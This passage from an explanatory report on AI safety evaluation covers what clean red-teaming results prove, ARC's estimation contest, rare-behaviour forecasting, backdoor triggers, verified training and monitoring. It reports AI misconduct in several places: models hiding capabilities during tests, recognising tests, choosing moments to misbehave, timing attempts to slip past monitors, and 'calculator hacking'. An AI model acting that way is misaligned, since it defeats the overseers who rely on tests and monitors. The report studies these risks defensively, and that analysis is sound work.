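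Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, with a budget equivalent to about 65,000 runs. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

*A technique census of Phase 1*, an August 2026 survey of the published entries, gives some reasons. A participant compiled it with the help of a language model, and the top-ranked teams had not published their methods. One entrant measured the plain Gaussian method's squared error at about 40 times that of ordinary sampling. Another found that errors in the estimated means neither grow nor shrink from layer to layer, so they accumulate over all 32 layers. The gain from the Center's third-order method fell from 46-fold in networks with four layers to 1.3-fold in networks with 32, and a fourth-order version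 ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

Some of the difficulty comes from neurons whose inputs are close to zero, where a ReLU switches on or off. In deep networks, these neurons tend to switch together, and an estimator that treats them separately does not account for this. The best published entries still ran the network on many inputs but chose them more carefully. Two teams independently replaced random inputs with the same set of 66,048 evenly spread directions.

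For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make the Center's approach more competitive. In August, one entrant reported in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) that an average giving three quarters of the weight to a propagation method and one quarter to sampling was more accurate than either alone.

The contest is evidence against using the Center's current methods to estimate typical behaviour in deep networks. It is weaker evidence about tail probabilities, because the score depended on average outputs, and every sample helps estimate an average. If a catastrophe has a probability of $10^{-18}$, even careful sampling from $D$ will not find it. But a propagation method that estimates averages inaccurately after 32 layers is unlikely to estimate the probability of rare events reliably at that depth.

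### Networks that have learned something

The Center's method works for wide random networks, but no method yet does the same for trained ones. It starts with Gaussian approximations and tracks the largest corrections to them, which in random networks are the low-order ones. Training can make a few particular high-order corrections much more important, and the method would need a way to identify them. The Center compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which is still missing, would be a rule for updating the estimator's advice after each step of training.

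In November 2025, the Center reported substantial progress, but not a complete solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training sets only the final weights. Fully trained networks seem to be much harder. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of tiny networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The largest one that the Center's researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They had also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, but had not succeeded.

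Some critics of the programme have worked on it, including David Matolcsi, who contributed to the Center's tail-risk research and published a critique called *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. Winer replies that the critique appeared before much of what the Center now considers central, including most of the work on matching sampling. That work has given the Center a measurable target and several solved cases, but none of those cases has the learned structure that would make a model dangerous.

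### Detectors and distributions

Even a perfect estimator would measure only how often the detector goes off. The Center says it doesn't know how to build a detector that catches every kind of catastrophe and rarely goes off for a useful, harmless model. Its default plan is to have a weaker but trusted AI system examine each action the stronger model proposes. The weaker system could take more time, question the stronger model about parts of the action, run its own experiments and flag anything it didn't understand.

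A detector like this can miss catastrophes or raise false alarms. If it catches only a small fraction of catastrophes, the estimate will be too low, but a deceptive model may still get a higher estimate than a harmless one. If it has no chance of recognising some kinds of catastrophe, and the stronger model can identify which ones, a deceptive model can get an estimate of zero. False alarms make the estimate too high, which can hide the difference between a harmless model and a deceptive one. This would happen if a harmless model set off the detector by accident on one input in a billion and a deceptive model revealed itself on only one in a trillion.

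Training makes a weak detector more dangerous. If a developer trains a model to lower the estimate, the model can do so either by behaving better or by producing catastrophes that the detector misses. To prevent the latter, the Center hopes to add a second test, $A(x)$, which equals 1 when an output looks harmless for an unusual reason, for example because the model has tampered with a camera. The developer would then train the model to keep both $C$ and $A$ at zero. This would require an explanation of why the detector normally reports no catastrophe, which is at least as ambitious as the explanations needed for estimation. The Center has given detectors lower priority because it thinks it is more likely to fail at estimation.

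An estimate also applies only to the distribution $D$. Developers could broaden $D$ by adding noise to the training data or by having another AI system generate realistic but unusual situations. If the estimator can work from a description of $D$, they could choose a distribution that nobody can sample from, such as inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048.

The Center's methods for random networks assume inputs with a simple mathematical form, but a developer often has only a large collection of past inputs and no formula for what users will send. Winer lists such real-world distributions among the problems the Center still has to solve. An estimate could also be correct for $D$ but far too low for deployment if $D$ leaves out an event that only the model can predict.

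## What does a clean red-teaming result show?

Nobody can yet reliably estimate a trained model's chance of catastrophe from its weights, so developers rely mainly on running the model. If they find no catastrophic outputs, they can put an upper limit on how often the model produces them on inputs like the ones they tried. The clean result is much weaker evidence about inputs that the tests could not have included. In this report, the tasks are finding catastrophic inputs and estimating their probability, and "average" means the average over inputs to one model.

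### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose a tester runs a model on $N$ inputs drawn independently from the distribution $D$ of users' inputs, and a reliable catastrophe detector flags none of the outputs. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^N$. The tester can rule out every rate that makes this chance smaller than 5%, so the highest remaining rate is

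$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

*CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula to AI systems that learned by trial and error. It calculates that about 45 clean runs are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that a system fails less than 5% of the time.

After a million clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as three per million queries. For a model that answers a billion queries a day, that is up to 3,000 failures a day. To bring the limit below one expected failure a year at that volume, the tester needs about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ clean tests, or three years of the model's traffic. At a tenth of a cent per test, they would cost more than a billion dollars, before the cost of checking the outputs.

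A red team chooses inputs it expects to cause trouble rather than drawing them from $D$, so its results apply to $D$ only as far as its inputs cover those users will send. Suppose the red team samples inputs from its own distribution, and no input is more than $c$ times as likely to come from a user as from the red team. Then the failure rate in deployment is at most $c$ times the red team's, or about $3c/N$ after a clean result. If the red team takes a tenth of its inputs from ordinary traffic, $c$ is at most 10. But if users will send something the red team would never produce, such as next year's news, no $c$ works and the test puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment.

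Developers also fix the failures they find, so they may want to know whether the model has kinds of failure they haven't seen. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, compare this to estimating the chance that the next animal a biologist sees will belong to a new species. The classic estimate is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of animals seen. If 12 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 10,000 sessions, the chance that the next session will bring a new kind is about 0.12%.

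If a developer recalculates an ordinary 95% limit after every test and stops as soon as it looks good, the limit will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Li and colleagues give a limit that stays valid no matter how the developer decides when to stop. The basic version requires independent draws from $D$, but they extend it to tests drawn from a different distribution when the difference is known.

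For tasks with several steps, the meaning of a clean record also depends on what happens after a failed step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, where an AI agent has failed all ten tests of each step. It calculates how many attempts the agent could make in deployment, counting each try at a step as one attempt, while its chance of completing the task stays below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The result is at least 169 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

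The clean record is consistent with a success rate of nearly 9% on every step. At that rate, the chance of four successes in a row is about 0.00006, but an agent that keeps its progress after a failure doesn't need four in a row. Both answers assume that the agent is no better at any step in deployment than it was in the tests, which the tests can't establish.

### Littlewood and Strigini's argument

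Engineers faced the limits of testing long before language models existed. Civil aircraft systems were required to have fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that nobody could show that complex software met such a requirement.

They assume that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and that the tester starts with no idea what it is. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of at least $t$ more is

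$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After a run without failures, a system therefore has only an even chance of running that long again without failing. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the tester needs to have already seen a billion, or about 114,000 years. To be 95% sure that the next year will be free of failures, the tester needs 19 failure-free years. An AI developer can shorten the wait by testing many copies of a model at once, but the total amount of testing needed stays the same.

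The tester could start with a stronger belief that the software is reliable, but then that belief does most of the work. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours, and wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, essentially has to believe in the million before testing begins. Littlewood and Strigini look at several possible grounds for such a belief:

- A good record with earlier products helps only a little. If a method has worked $n$ times out of $n$, and the tester began with no opinion about it, the expected chance of success next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten safe products, that leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next one is not.
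- Several independently written versions of a program can check each other, but they tend to fail together because some inputs are difficult for all of them.
- A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real world.

Combining these kinds of evidence raises confidence somewhat, but not by the several orders of magnitude that the aircraft requirement would need.

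Finding and repairing faults gives diminishing returns because the most frequent faults appear first. In one project that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the tester can't simply add failure-free hours from before the repair to those after it. This is a serious problem for neural networks, because retraining one on a few failures can change its behaviour on any other input.

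### Forecasting from near misses

Language models usually generate words by sampling from a probability distribution, so the same query can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one another time. Testers can therefore learn from queries that have not yet caused a failure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces a given bad output. They then extrapolate from the worst queries in a small test set to the worst query in a much larger deployment. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. They find that $-\log Q(n)$ often falls as a power of $n$, shrinking by about the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold.

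Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-6}$. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold, it will be about 1.9 for the worst query in ten million. That query would produce the bad output about once in 80 tries, although the testers may never have seen it.

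Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. They fitted the trend to the ten worst queries in a test set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all set sizes and models, the average error was a factor of about 50, and the forecast was too low about a third of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling many answers and judging them.

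In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a more efficient way to measure the probability that a model gives a harmful answer. They first showed that testing a single answer to each query can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when it always chose the most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each query, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the queries.

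One method applies importance sampling to a model's answers rather than its inputs. Researchers alter the internal activity of a copy of the model to make harmful answers more common, sample from that copy, then correct for the change. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

The estimates were very sensitive to the query's wording. For one query to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was $5 \times 10^{-12}$, but a paraphrase raised it to 0.0015. Angell and colleagues could still predict the highest risk among unseen paraphrases, because those came from the same collection as the seen ones. The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful.

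Other methods change the distribution of inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) learns which inputs a model is likely to get wrong and samples them more often. It measured error rates between 0.1% and 0.01% with a relative standard error of about 1%. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses only black-box access to find prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive answers, working through increasing levels of severity. If one prompt in ten passes the first level, and one in ten of those that pass each level also passes the next, then one prompt in a million passes the sixth. Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities refer to an artificial distribution of prompts and are not estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

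A planted trigger would break the assumptions behind all these methods. If the trigger is a secret 128-bit value, the ten worst queries in a test set reflect only the model's ordinary weaknesses, so Jones and colleagues' forecast would be the same with or without the backdoor. Angell and colleagues' altered model might well produce the catastrophic answer without the trigger. Their method would then correctly calculate that the original model almost never gives that answer to that query, but the result would not apply to queries that contain the trigger. The stepwise method would have no steps to follow, because an almost correct trigger has no effect.

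### Five ways a catastrophic input can arrive

The meaning of a clean result depends on how a catastrophic input might reach the model after release. In the table, "hardness" means no efficient search can find the input.

| How the input arrives | Does hardness prevent it? | What a clean test supports |
|---|---|---|
| A user sends it by chance | Yes | A failure rate below about $3/N$ on similar inputs |
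| An attacker without the key searches for it | Yes | An attacker with the same methods and budget will probably fail |
| Someone who holds the key sends it | No | Almost nothing |
| The model chooses its own moment to misbehave | No | Little, if the model can recognise tests |
| An event in the world supplies it | No | Nothing about inputs that depend on the event |

Accidental failures are most troublesome when they are too rare for tests to find but still common enough to occur in use. A model that fails on one query in a billion has a 99.9% chance of passing a million tests, but will fail about once a day if it answers a billion queries a day. But users will practically never send a catastrophic input by accident if it contains a random 128-bit value.

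With the signature backdoor, the proof that no efficient tester can find a trigger also applies to attackers who don't have the key. Without such a proof, a failed search shows only that finding an input is probably hard with the methods the red team used. FAR.AI's estimates of what a jailbreak would cost have the same limit. A red team that can read the weights has an advantage over outsiders who can't. But attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is in use, and they can use search methods invented after the test.

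In the other three cases, only the tester has to solve the hard search problem. The key holder already has the trigger, a deceptive model only has to detect an opportunity to misbehave, and the factors of RSA-2048 can appear in any user's prompt once someone publishes them.

By Bayes' rule, a clean result changes little if the red team was very unlikely to find a backdoor. If a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor, and the red team would find an existing one 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.1%. If the red team would find it with probability $2^{-100}$, the chance is still 1% to 30 decimal places.

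The $3/N$ formula also assumes that failures are independent, which they may not be in these three cases. Suppose an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year, and would make the model fail on every query for a day. At a billion queries a day, the expected number of failures is a million a year, though most years would have none. If the developer noticed and switched the model off after an hour, about 42 million queries would already have failed.

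### Evidence about how the model was made

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Since tests reveal almost nothing about key holders, a safety case needs other evidence that no one has a key. That evidence can come from how the developer made the model.

Verified training is evidence that the weights came from an agreed procedure. The developer could record digital fingerprints of the code, data and random seed before training, then save copies of the weights at regular intervals during training. An auditor could rerun parts of the training to check that each saved copy leads to the next. This would make it harder for a saboteur to secretly add a signature check to the finished model, because no step of the agreed training would produce that change.

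However, spot checks are unlikely to catch a single change. If the auditor divides the run into 10,000 parts and reruns 100 at random, the chance of picking the one altered part is 1%. A 95% chance requires rerunning 9,500 parts, which takes almost as much computation as the full training run. The auditor also has to tolerate small differences, because large training runs rarely give exactly the same numbers on different hardware. A cryptographic proof could cover every step, but producing it takes extra computation.

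As the cosine network showed, verifying the code and data isn't enough if the saboteur controls the random numbers, so the developer also needs a trusted source of randomness. That source should supply the seed only after the developer has finalized the code and data, so that nobody can adapt them to it.

Provenance records show where the data and weights came from. If developers know who supplied each training document, they can exclude untrusted sources or search them for poisoned examples. A fingerprint of the final weights lets them confirm that the model they deploy is the one they tested. But a trusted supplier can still unknowingly pass on poisoned text.

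All this evidence concerns tampering. Even a perfect record of an honest training run doesn't rule out accidental catastrophic inputs or a deceptive model. If the catastrophe depends on the model's own choice or on a future event, the developer has to either understand the model well enough to discover the condition that triggers it or limit what the model can do.

### Limits at run time

Limiting what a model can do at run time can reduce the harm from a trigger nobody has found. A developer can withhold access to dangerous tools, require human approval for irreversible actions, and stop a model when a monitor raises an alarm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes layers of such limits: sandboxes that contain models during research, close monitoring when staff use the models, and further protections after public release.

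Monitoring doesn't necessarily take a prohibitive amount of compute. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% more compute. The Alignment Research Center may be right that a very thorough detector would take too much compute to run on every output, but a monitor that uses less could still catch many catastrophes.

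Two layers of protection can support a much stronger claim than either alone, but only if they fail independently. Suppose tests show that a model attempts something catastrophic on at most three queries in a million, and that a monitor misses at most one attempt in 10,000. If the failures are independent, a catastrophe gets through on at most three queries in ten billion. At a billion queries a day, that still allows about one every three days. If the model can predict which attempts the monitor will miss and makes only those, the monitor adds no protection. Littlewood and Strigini gave a similar warning about separately written programs, although those programs failed together unintentionally.

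### Negative results in company rules and law

Under company rules, a clean result can matter most when it shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". This requirement doesn't apply to models below the threshold, so a model that hid its abilities during testing could avoid the safeguards.

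Under the framework, people decide what is sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Even in aviation, when Littlewood and Strigini wrote their article, certification guidance set no numerical limit for software errors, because no available method could confirm with enough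 confidence that software met one.

Some of OpenAI's guidelines call for scrutiny of favourable evidence. As 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for gaps in the safety case, and each senior leader who reviews it can veto the training run. Developers should also track whether a model recognises tests and changes its behaviour, which affects how much a clean result should count. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

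OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* connects the company's risk process to two laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU AI Act. The EU act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing. The California act requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and summaries of their assessments. Neither law sets a maximum failure rate or specifies how many clean tests are enough.

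*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical certificate for AI regulation, which would give an upper limit on a system's failure rate and a level of confidence. Regulators would have to accept some chance that the true rate exceeds that limit. The proposal uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a very loose limit when failures are rare. After a million clean tests, the 95% limit is about 0.12%, roughly 400 times $3/N$. A system that is safe enough could therefore fail certification. Whether the limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality or $3/N$, the certificate would cover only the distribution of inputs in the tests.

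The same difficulty appears in older safety standards. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### The case for testing

Tests are most useful when they find a catastrophic input, because that proves the model has one, whatever the developer believed about the training process. The UK AI Security Institute's record of finding universal jailbreaks suggests that a determined red team can often find serious failures. Testing also looks more promising if Christiano and colleagues are right that ordinary training rarely produces cryptographic backdoors.

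Tests can also predict common failures fairly well if they resemble real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. They used the results to forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, they usually predicted the direction correctly. They also compared their method, where possible, with tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. In those categories, their method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time and the other tests 54%.

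Models also suspected a test about as rarely in the replayed conversations as in real traffic, and far less often than in traditional tests. This makes it harder for a model to behave well only when someone is testing it, though replaying conversations wouldn't expose a model that is waiting for a future event before misbehaving. An audit of the replayed conversations would have found a new form of cheating in GPT-5.1, called calculator hacking, before the model's release.

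Such forecasts can be far off. In the same study, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, especially in how the model's tools behaved. Better engineering might reduce these differences. They set a threshold of about 0.003% for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour. At a billion replies a day, a behaviour just below that threshold would occur nearly 30,000 times a day, which may be acceptable for minor cheating but not for a catastrophe.

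Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the system around a computer so that its software doesn't need to be ultra-reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it has performed in tests. A nuclear plant's designers must get the rest of the required safety from separate mechanisms. An AI developer could do the same by claiming only the failure rate that its tests support, and giving the model only as much power as is safe at that rate.
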